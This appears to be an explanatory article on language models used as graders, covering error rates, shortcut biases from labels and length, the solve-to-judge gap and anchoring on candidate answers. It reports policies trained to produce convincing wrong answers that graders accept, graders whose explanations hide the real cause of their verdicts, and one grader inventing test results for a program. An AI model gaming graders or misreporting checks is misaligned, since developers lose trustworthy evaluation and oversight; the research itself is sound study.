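# Model graders that work out their own answer first: methods, training rewards and evidence on shortcut errors

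## What is model-graded evaluation, and what counts as a shortcut error?

In model-graded evaluation, one language model assesses what another has written. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to produce text of its own. Its developers need to know how often its answers are right and whether a change in training helped. The assessing model is the *grader*, and the output it assesses is the *candidate*. Researchers also call the grader a judge, a verifier, a critic or a generative reward model, and they often call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

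Developers use model graders because code and human graders each have limits. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code that compares strings or runs tests is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it fails valid answers that are worded unexpectedly. Human experts set the standard of quality but are slow. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the time needed to label five models' feedback on 366 faulty student programs at about 200 person-hours. A model grader can handle free-form text at scale, but its verdicts can vary from run to run, and developers have to check them against human verdicts before relying on them.

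### What a grader receives and returns

Most graders are ordinary language models prompted with written instructions and the material to assess. *Model Grading*, the documentation for evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a typical setup. The prompt contains the question, the candidate answer and a criterion, for example that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. The instructions ask the grader to reason in writing and end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The software reads the last grade in the grader's output, because a candidate answer can itself contain "GRADE: C" and the grader may repeat it before giving a verdict.

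In *pointwise* grading, the grader sees one candidate and gives one verdict, either a yes or no or a number on a scale. In *pairwise* grading, it sees two candidates for the same question and picks the better one. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives sample prompts for both, with a score from 1 to 10 for pointwise grading and a choice of "A", "B" or a tie for pairwise. A pairwise verdict ranks the candidates but doesn't show whether either is right, since the better of two wrong answers still wins. Pairwise grading is therefore central to collecting preferences, while *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points to pointwise scoring for jobs that need an absolute judgment, such as marking a student's solution.

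Pairwise graders also tend to favour the candidate in a particular position, by as much as 10 to 15 percentage points according to Roitman. The usual precaution is to grade each pair twice with the order swapped. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) averages the two results. It also converts pointwise scores into preferences for the higher-scoring candidate, so that pointwise and pairwise grading can be compared on the same data.

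Graders also differ in what they can compare the candidate with. In *reference-free* grading, the grader sees only the question and the candidate. In *reference-based* grading, it also sees a reference solution, an answer supplied as a standard. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) notes that giving the grader this target discourages a preference for wordy or irrelevant material. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured the effect of references on five sets of human preference judgments. Eleven open-source models scored each output separately from 1 to 5, and the output with the higher score counted as the grader's choice. On average, the graders matched the human choice 67.8 percent of the time without a reference and 73.6 percent with one. The gain is modest, and it concerns preferences, where there may be no single right answer.

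A drawback of references is that they may not exist for a new question from a user or a problem that nobody has solved yet.

### Where developers use graders

The oldest use of model graders is scoring benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models. The grader marks every candidate answer, and the share it accepts becomes the model's reported score. A second use is choosing among several candidates that a model writes for one question. The grader scores them, and the system either returns the highest scorer (best-of-N sampling) or discards the rejected ones (rejection sampling).

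The third use is in reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and feedback. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes an answer and receives a *reward*, a single number that rates the answer. An *update* then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Over many rounds, the policy moves toward whatever is rewarded, whether or not its developers meant to reward it.

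When a grader supplies the reward, its verdicts directly affect training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models to write research reports, uses a grader that scores each report from 0 to 4 on one criterion at a time. Each score is divided by four and included in the reward. Grading during training can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 320 prompts, with another 81 held back to check its progress. Experts had written about seven yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a Google model did the grading for roughly $12 over 50 training steps.

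A wrong verdict distorts the score on a benchmark and gives the user a bad answer in best-of-N sampling. In training, the model learns from it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the method changes the model gradually, by sampling many answers and choosing the best, and that it cannot work on a task where the model never succeeds. The same process also reinforces wrong answers if the policy occasionally produces them and the grader accepts them, so they become more common after the next update.

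### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and a single agreement figure doesn't show which error it made. The table below uses invented data for 100 problems, each with one candidate answer. The last column gives the results when the grader separately solved the same problems itself.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total | Problems the grader solves correctly itself |
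|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate is correct | 88 | 2 | 90 | 78 |
| Candidate is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 96 | 4 | 100 | 84 |

The grader's verdict is right for 88 of the 90 correct candidates and 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so it agrees with the truth 90 percent of the time. A program that accepted every candidate without reading it would also agree 90 percent of the time. The grader's *false-accept rate*, the share of wrong candidates it accepts, is 80 percent (8 of 10). Its *false-reject rate*, the share of correct candidates it rejects, is about 2 percent (2 of 90).

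*Solve accuracy* is the share of problems the grader answers correctly when it solves them itself, here 84 percent. In the row of wrong candidates, the grader can solve six of the ten problems, yet it rejected only two of the ten candidates. It therefore accepted wrong answers to at least four problems it could solve.

Real graders show the same pattern. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on high-school Python programs and compared their judgments with human experts' labels. Most of the models accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught fewer than 25 percent of the invalid items, a false-accept rate above 75 percent. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a grader with those rates would still agree with the experts about nine times in ten. Whenever wrong answers are rare, a grader can have high overall agreement with experts and still accept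 most of the wrong answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but also rejected more valid feedback than any other model. The study tested models from 2025 and earlier on a single task, so the exact rates may not apply to current graders.

Graders can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader's marks on answers to legal questions with human marks and found 88.3 percent agreement, about the same as for the previous grader. This grader rejected 15 percent of the answers that humans called correct and accepted only about 3 percent of those they called wrong. It tended to mark down answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. Two graders can therefore have almost the same agreement with humans but be unsuitable for different purposes, because they make opposite kinds of error.

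The two rates also determine how far a grader distorts a benchmark. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work this out. In the terms used above, their formula reads:

measured pass rate = (1 − false-reject rate) × true pass rate + false-accept rate × (1 − true pass rate)

For the grader in the table, a model that is truly right 90 percent of the time gets a measured score of 96 percent. A much weaker model, right 60 percent of the time, would get about 91 percent from the same grader. A gap of 30 points has shrunk to about 5. In general the true gap between two models shrinks by the factor 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate, which for this grader is 0.18. (This assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.)

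Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing graders by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of wrong candidates rejected. The grader in the table scores 59 percent on this measure, where coin-flipping scores 50. In 100,000 simulated selections, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three graders 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for plain agreement. Computing either error rate requires a set of answers that people have also marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a set to estimate both rates, because the raw share of answers a grader marks correct is generally a biased estimate of the share that are actually correct.

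### Spurious correlations and shortcut errors

Error rates show how often a grader is wrong, but not why. One possible reason is that the grader based its verdict on something unrelated to correctness.

Machine-learning researchers knew about this kind of failure long before anyone used language models as graders. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes image classifiers that recognised cows well until the cows stood somewhere other than on grass. Cows and grass appeared together in the training pictures, so the classifiers could identify cows by detecting grass. The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

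The link between cows and grass is a *spurious correlation*, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines as a correlation between what is being predicted and a feature irrelevant to the task. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. The correlation may still be real. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the night's brightness, which vary together because both follow the moon, even though altering the tide would not change the brightness.

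Suppose a grader is judging two answers to this question: if a price is cut by 20 percent and then raised by 20 percent, how does it compare with the original? The correct answer is 4 percent lower, since 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The first candidate replies only "4 percent lower". The second sets out numbered steps under headings, claims that equal percentages cancel, says it has double-checked the result, and concludes that the price is unchanged. The grader accepts the second answer.

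A *shortcut error* is a wrong verdict caused by a feature that tends to go with quality but does not constitute it, such as length, tone or a stated source. For example, people and models who take care over a problem tend to write out their steps and get the answer right, so worked steps and right answers often appear together in a large body of text. But adding headings to a wrong answer doesn't make it right. For reward models, the graders that supply rewards in training, *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like phrases as such features, and warns that training a policy against a grader that relies on them can amplify the bias.

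Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. The headings are a shortcut only because the grader is assessing whether the answer is right. They would be fair evidence if it were assessing how clearly the solution is laid out.

The word "caused" in the definition suggests a test, which is to remove the headings and the claim of double-checking, keep the wrong conclusion, and grade the answer again. If the grader now rejects the answer, the presentation caused the error. Strong graders can resist much of the influence of presentation. In one comparison that Roitman reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 judged 94.6 percent of pairs correctly when style favored the wrong answer, compared with 74.8 percent for a cheaper grader that returns a verdict without written reasoning.

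Random noise is one of two other sources of wrong verdicts that are easily confused with shortcuts. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the grade of a borderline answer can change from one run to the next, as UK AISI warns. Grading the same answer many times and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise, but does little for an error that goes in the same direction every time. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of their 14 graders, it still caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Independent noise would largely have cancelled out in that vote, though the experiment doesn't establish which features misled the graders.

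A grader can also make errors because it lacks the knowledge to solve the problem. If it treats equal percentage changes as cancelling out, it will accept "unchanged" from a terse candidate as readily as from a polished one, and stripping the headings will make no difference. Solve accuracy helps distinguish these errors from shortcut errors, because lack of knowledge doesn't explain a wrong verdict on a problem the grader reliably solves on its own. In practice the two overlap. A grader that cannot work out the answer has little besides appearance to go on, so it is more likely to use shortcuts, and removing the shortcut would still leave it unable to solve the problem.

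In reference-free grading, the grader has no reference solution. The remedy studied here is for the grader to work out its own answer first and use it as the reference, as in reference-based grading. The grader can then check the candidate answer against its own instead of relying only on how the candidate looks, but its own answer can be wrong.

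## Which irrelevant features sway model graders?

Researchers can check whether headings misled a grader in one case by removing them from the wrong answer and grading it again. To learn which features sway graders in general, they repeat this test over many answers. With the same question and candidate answers, they change one feature that doesn't affect quality and count how often the verdict changes.

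### Swapping a label

A label is the easiest feature to change because changing it leaves the answer's wording alone. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tests graders with invented labels. The grader sees a question and two answers, each with a one-sentence label, for example that the first dates from 2025 and the second from 1950. It picks the better answer and gives a short reason. The researchers then swap the labels and ask again. A grader that judges only the answers will make the same choice both times. If its choice changes, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, unless the answers are equally good.

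Two rates summarise the results:

verdict-shift rate = share of pairs where the grader picks answer 1 when answer 1 has label A and answer 2 has label B − share where it picks answer 1 when the labels are swapped

cue-acknowledgement rate = number of explanations that mention the label ÷ number of explanations

A positive shift means that the grader favours label A. The answers stay in the same order, so a tendency to pick the first answer raises both shares and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

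For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. It picked the first answer 72 times when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42 times when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 points. The paper describes this shift as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but it is a net figure, because flips in opposite directions cancel. If 34 verdicts had moved toward the newer label and 4 toward the older one, the result would still be 30. The share of verdicts that changed can therefore be higher than the reported rate, but not lower.

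### Source, date and education

The 2025 experiment tested two graders, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, on 100 pairs each from ELI5 and LitBench. ELI5 contains answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language, and LitBench contains pairs of short stories written to the same prompt. Both graders favoured the newer label on both collections, though Gemini's shift on the stories was only 4 points, a net change of four verdicts.

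An answer's stated source also swayed both graders. They favoured answers labelled "human" over those labelled "language model", and favoured either over those labelled "unknown". The label "expert" had a stronger effect than "human". On ELI5, GPT-4o shifted by 18 points between "expert" and "unknown" and by 7 between "human" and "unknown". Gemini's largest shift was 22 points, between "human" and "language model" on the stories.

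*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six graders and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table shows the shifts on LitBench in percentage points, with the acknowledgement rate in brackets.

| Grader | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
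| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama3-70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

The label affected some of these graders' verdicts more than the story did. Gender labels, by contrast, shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels had similarly small effects. Across all the labels, the average shift was about 18 points on the factual answers and 23 on the stories. Labels may matter less for factual answers because the grader can check them.

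The six graders date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also respond to labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To control for writing style, each model chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7, with each selection labelled as either the grader's own or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and all ten graders shifted in that direction. The true source made no detectable difference. Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's.

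Irrelevant text in the grader's instructions can also change its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) added text such as headers and version strings to the policy that four graders applied to 200 items. Between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of the verdicts flipped. Of the 43 flips, 35 went from "safe" to "unsafe", an imbalance that random variation alone would be unlikely to produce.

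### What the explanations leave out

In the 2025 experiment, the graders' explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned a label, even when changing only the label had changed the choice.

A rate of zero is less surprising if the label affected only some verdicts. If swapping the labels flips 30 verdicts in 100, the label may not have influenced the other 70, so even a fully candid grader would mention it far less than 100 percent of the time. The prompt also asked for the choice first and the reason second, and told the grader to consider correctness and clarity, which makes it more likely to give those as reasons. But neither point explains the result for Claude-3-Haiku, whose verdicts on the stories shifted by 71 points with the date while its explanations never mentioned the date.

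Someone who checks a grader by reading its explanations will therefore miss much of the bias. They may also overestimate a label's effect. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the ethnicity label in 46 percent of its explanations, yet its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Swapping the label and comparing the verdicts directly tests whether the label affects them.

A model's explanations can improve while its verdicts stay biased. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested eight models and found that 39.2 percent of their recommendations changed when only details such as the publication venue changed. Telling the models to disregard authority reduced their mentions of prestige more than it reduced the effect of prestige on their recommendations. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a similar result in which graders that saw a candidate's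 earlier scores moved toward them, and an instruction to ignore those scores didn't remove the effect.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare summaries, sometimes with false labels attached, and looked at the explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same. Roughly 43 percent of Mistral-7B's explanations in these cases leaned toward the wording of the label. For three of the other models, the figure was 10 percent or less.

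### Length

Length is harder to study than a label, because extra text can contain extra information. The evidence on length bias is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its graders on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions. The paper warns against generalising from a single grading prompt and a single way of measuring length.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger effects that differed between models. When one answer in a pair was padded with filler, three graders favoured the longer answer, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero is neutral. Claude leaned toward the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was missing real content, which made length a fair sign of quality, every grader chose the longer one at least 88 percent of the time.

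The largest effects come from a test on school mathematics problems in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The correct candidate was only a final number, about two tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), while the wrong candidate was a full written solution averaging 139 tokens. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 71.6 percent of the time. Claude-3.5-Haiku chose it 22.6 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The difference in length is extreme, and the correct candidate also shows no working, which leaves the grader less to check. Still, a grader that had worked out the right answer could have chosen the candidate that matched it.

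### Noticing the changes that matter

A grader that returned the same verdict on everything would pass all of these tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both how often a grader keeps its verdict after a harmless edit and how often it changes its verdict after an edit that should change it.

Their graders assessed whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. Rewriting the claim in a different register should not change the verdict, but extending it to all basins or deleting "may" should. Three people labelled 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority read as intended. The researchers converted each grader's numerical score into a verdict, using a cut-off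 they set so that every grader's verdict stayed the same on at least 90 percent of the harmless edits.

On average, the seven graders kept their verdict on 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9 percent of the edits that altered the meaning. That second figure ranged from 9.3 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The graders changed their verdict more often when an edit widened a claim (38.3 percent) than when it made a claim more confident (26.2 percent), and least often when it deleted a hedge such as "may" (21 percent). Most of the seven are small or inexpensive models, so stronger graders may do better. An edit may also change a grader's score without moving it past the cut-off, which leaves the verdict the same.

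A test of an irrelevant feature needs evidence that the feature is irrelevant, and the human labelling did not provide this for length. Early versions of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which readers often took to add a claim. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, readers still disagreed about whether extra detail left the meaning unchanged, so the researchers dropped both length edits.

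Chen and colleagues also found that surface features predict many of the labels developers use to check graders. On four public sets of paired answers, a program that used only features such as length and punctuation matched 55 to 67 percent of the labels, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader can therefore agree with people partly by relying on the same features.

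### Reward models that ignore the picture

Researchers can test the effects of labels and padding only because they thought of these features beforehand. A reward model can also learn patterns from its training data that nobody thought to test. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images.

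Each model was trained on one of three collections of answer pairs, with the preferred answer marked in each pair. On unseen pairs from the same collection, the models picked the preferred answer 91.4 percent of the time on average. On the other two collections, the average fell to 68.1 percent.

To find out why, the researchers trained and tested models without the images. Scores within each model's own collection fell by only 1.2 points on average, so the text alone was enough to identify the preferred answer in most cases. In one collection, POVID, the bad answers were good answers with false details inserted. The insertions often added description that the question hadn't asked for, so a model could learn to mark down extra description without checking it against the image. The model trained on POVID scored 100 percent on that collection and as low as 47.8 percent elsewhere. Balancing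 the lengths of the answers lowered the text-only scores only slightly, so length was a small part of the problem.

Patterns in the text alone also accounted for much of the failure on new collections. The ordinary multimodal models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the new pairs that a text-only model ranked incorrectly than on those it ranked correctly.

Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and gives each training pair a weight:

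weight = text-only model's loss ÷ (text-only model's loss + main model's loss)

The loss measures the error on that pair. Pairs that the text-only model gets wrong receive more weight, so the main model learns more from cases where the image matters. Accuracy on the other collections rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy within the same collection fell slightly, from 91.4 to 90.2. Without any selection, the benchmark score was 43.4. Choosing the best of 64 answers with an ordinary reward model trained on one of the collections lowered the score to 39.9, while choosing with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

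### Remedies that don't need the grader's own answer

*DynaCF* also changes the weights of training pairs, but it measures sensitivity to presentation directly. For each pair, it rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise features such as formatting and tone while keeping the content, then checks how far the reward model's scores move. Pairs whose scores move a lot receive less weight in the next update. For a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, this method raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 percent on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers. Guessing would also achieve 50 percent on pairs. Accuracy fell to 38.5 percent when the researchers computed the weights only once, before training. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) takes a related approach that penalises rewards for correlating with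 known shortcut features.

These methods require access to the grader's training. Yang and colleagues instead leave the grader unchanged and add a bias detector, a separate model that checks whether a bias explains each verdict. If so, the detector writes out its reasoning and the grader judges again. Across eight graders and four kinds of bias, a detector with 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points. The gains were largest on the mathematics test, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6 to 91.2 percent. Its accuracy rose only from 51.8 to 58.8 percent when it had read a false claim that 90 percent of people preferred the worse answer.

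A bias detector can also learn a shortcut. When the researchers reversed the mathematics test so that the longer answer was always right, a detector trained only on yes-or-no bias labels dropped to zero accuracy. The detector trained on written reasoning remained robust.

Another option is to have graders finalize their notes before they score. Tapwal and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, with notes that included quotations from the texts. Padding one summary moved 4 to 11 percent of verdicts toward it under a plain prompt, and at most 2 percent under this procedure. Giving graders a list of criteria without having them finalize notes was worse than the plain prompt, with 9 to 14 percent of verdicts moving. The study reports no confidence intervals. The procedure also led graders to declare more ties, which suited this test because most of the pairs were equivalent in content.

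### Which shortcuts could the grader's own answer counter?

The case for having a grader work out its own answer first is clearest when the shortcut leads it to misjudge correctness. In the mathematics test, a grader that has worked out the right number can compare it with the two-token answer, so the length of the wrong solution no longer matters. The same applies to a question about an image if the grader works out its answer from the image.

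When a task is a matter of taste, a grader's own answer can't settle which candidate is better. If the grader writes its own story before comparing two others, neither is worse for differing from it. Writing the story might still help the grader think about what the prompt calls for. The largest label effects in the studies by Marioriyad and colleagues came from tasks that depend on taste. Chae and colleagues likewise used creative work and research proposals, and they note that the effect of their labels on tasks with verifiable answers remains unclear.

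Labels that describe an answer's source can mislead a grader even when the question has a right answer, because they may influence the grader while it solves the problem. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models questions and added a note that attributed a wrong answer to a verified source. In seven of the models, the note overturned 45 to 88 percent of the answers that had been correct without it. These models were answering questions rather than grading, but a grader that solves a problem with such a note in view is exposed to the same influence.

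Graders may still be swayed after working out the right answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied graders that can use tools to investigate a task, and gave them a planted verdict from an earlier "pre-screening". One of its error categories, "over-trust", covers graders that reached the right conclusion themselves and then switched to the planted verdict.

An easier precaution against labels of this kind is to delete them before the grader sees the prompt. When Chae and colleagues withheld the labels and accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, they found no significant preference for a grader's own work. Deletion is harder when the claim of authority is part of the candidate, such as a statement in an answer that it comes from a textbook, because removing the claim means editing the answer the grader is supposed to assess.

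## Why do graders misjudge answers to problems they can solve?

A grader's own answer is useful as a reference only if the grader can solve the problem. Many graders can solve a problem and still return the wrong verdict on someone else's answer to it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, call this the *solve-to-judge gap*:

solve-to-judge gap = P(verdict wrong | grader solves the problem correctly)

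To measure how often graders misjudge answers to problems they can solve, researchers give a grader each problem twice, once to solve and once with candidate answers to judge. They then count the wrong verdicts on the problems it solved.

### How large is the gap?

Sun and colleagues tested 12 graders on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, from the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) collection. The problems came from MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Four graders were general models and eight were specially trained as graders. The table shows five of the 12, with percentages averaged over the three sets of problems.

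| Grader | Solves the problem | Judges the pair correctly | Solve-to-judge gap | Judges correctly when given the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 60.0 | 37.3 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6 | 64.2 | 30.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 66.7 | 29.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5 | 79.4 | 16.0 | 94.4 |
| RM-R1-32B (trained as a grader) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 13.9 | 96.5 |

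The gap ranges from 14.9 to 35.2 percent in the paper's text and from 13.9 to 37.3 percent in its detailed results. Both upper figures are large, because guessing between two candidates is wrong only 50 percent of the time. A grader that guessed on 70 percent of the problems it could solve, and judged the rest perfectly, would have a gap of 35 percent.

Being able to solve a problem may not help the weakest graders judge answers to it. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B judged 66.3 percent of pairs correctly when it could solve the problem, and its overall accuracy implies about 68 percent when it couldn't. Stronger graders do benefit. The same calculation for RRM-32B, another trained grader, gives 85 percent on the MMLU-Pro problems it could solve and about 57 percent on the others.

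The gap also appears in pointwise grading. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answer 905 trivia questions and then grade other models' answers. The paper reports 80 to 90 percent grading accuracy on questions the graders had answered correctly, though its pooled counts come to 77 to 79 percent. The graders' verdicts often disagreed with their own answers, sometimes for the better. They accepted 73 to 89 percent of the correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

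### Are the problems simply harder?

One explanation is that the misjudged problems are at the edge of the grader's ability. Some "solved" problems are certainly lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get 25 percent right, and Qwen2.5-7B solved only 32 percent. Its 44.5 percent gap on GPQA is therefore weak evidence about problems it understood. But luck can't explain much of the 33.7 percent gap on MATH, where the grader has to produce the answer itself. The grader may solve some of these problems on one attempt and fail them on the next, since Sun and colleagues sampled its outputs with some randomness.

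A problem's difficulty helps explain why graders reject correct answers, but not why they accept wrong answers to easy problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers to about 4,400 problems, and measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Graders accepted correct answers more often as the problems got easier, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend. Which model had written a wrong answer mattered more, because stronger models' errors were harder to catch.

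Judging is not always harder than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to frontier mathematics problems step by step. The models agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had solved correctly. A grader that accepted every step would agree with the annotators only on the correct steps, so these models must have caught some of their own errors.

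### Does solving get worse inside a grading prompt?

Sun and colleagues attribute these misjudgments to models becoming worse at solving problems when they switch from solving to judging. When prompted to compare two long answers, a grader may never work through the problem properly. However, Sun and colleagues don't report how often graders reach the right answer while judging, which would test this explanation.

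In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the sum is 8 + 2 = 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own, but as a grader it praised a candidate solution that had halved the 4 instead of doubling it and arrived at (2, 2), and it criticised the correct solution for using (8, 2). The transcript is consistent with two explanations: the grader may have solved the problem badly this time, or the wrong solution may have misled it.

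When the researchers put the true answer in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter graders judged 92.6 to 96.5 percent of pairs correctly (last column of the table). Most of their errors therefore came from not having the right answer available when they judged. The experiment doesn't show whether the graders had failed to solve the problem, solved it carelessly or let a candidate answer mislead them, because supplying the true answer fixes all three.

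It also shows that graders can misjudge answers even when they have the correct one. The 7-billion-parameter graders scored only 82.6 to 91.5 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B misjudged about a quarter of the GPQA pairs despite being given the true answer.

### Anchoring on the candidate

*Anchoring* occurs when the candidate's answer influences the conclusion that the grader treats as its own. In the earlier example, a price is cut by 20 percent and then raised by 20 percent. A grader that has just read the candidate's claim that equal percentages cancel may repeat this step in its own working, conclude that the price is unchanged, and report that the candidate's answer matches its own.

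Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, offers a way to detect this. Suppose a grader works out its answer independently of the candidate and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself, so:

false-accept rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

Here solve accuracy covers only the problems whose candidates are wrong. A false-accept rate above this limit means that the grader isn't judging independently.

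Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small Qwen3 model as the grader. The grader could solve 93 percent of the problems, so inability to solve them could explain errors on at most 7 percent. When the prompt told it to recompute the answer and compare, it accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong candidates. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate, it accepted only 1.2 percent, even though the candidate was still in view. Seeing the candidate therefore didn't cause the errors by itself. The wrong answers were unusually convincing because they came from a model trained to produce answers the grader would accept, but the grader had accepted 65 percent of wrong answers even before that training.

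Zhou also converts the excess over the limit into a minimum amount of information passing from the candidate into the grader's "own" answer:

information ≥ 2 × (false-accept rate − (1 − solve accuracy))²

With these figures the result is 2 × 0.649² ≈ 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits. This holds only if the grader solved the problem and then compared answers, as instructed. It may instead have approved an answer that looked right without solving the problem, or reached the right answer and ignored it. The excess shows that the verdicts depended on the candidate answer, but it doesn't show at which step that happened.

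Transcripts from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) show graders at work. A stronger model, the proposer, answered a problem and argued for its answer, and a weaker model, the grader, judged whether the answer was right. In some runs a critic also commented. One set of tasks was ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver must apply to a new grid. The graders were Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5.

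In 89 to 100 percent of the false accepts on these puzzles, the grader adopted the proposer's rule and worked through the proposer's examples without checking the rule against the held-out grid. In one case, the proposer described the output as four copies of the input, two of them flipped. Opus 4.5 used this description to confirm row after row and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the description, but the grader never checked the description against it.

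A single model, Claude Opus, labelled the transcripts behind these figures, and nobody has checked its labels against human ones. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, and Opus 4.5 only 28.8 percent, so most of the errors were probably on puzzles the graders couldn't solve. They adopted the proposer's rule partly because they had no rule of their own.

The programming tasks in the same study are more relevant to this question, because the graders solved 52 to 65 percent of the problems. When the two weaker graders accepted wrong programs, they mostly restated the proposer's claims as if they had checked them. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table of test results in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the program contained no such case.

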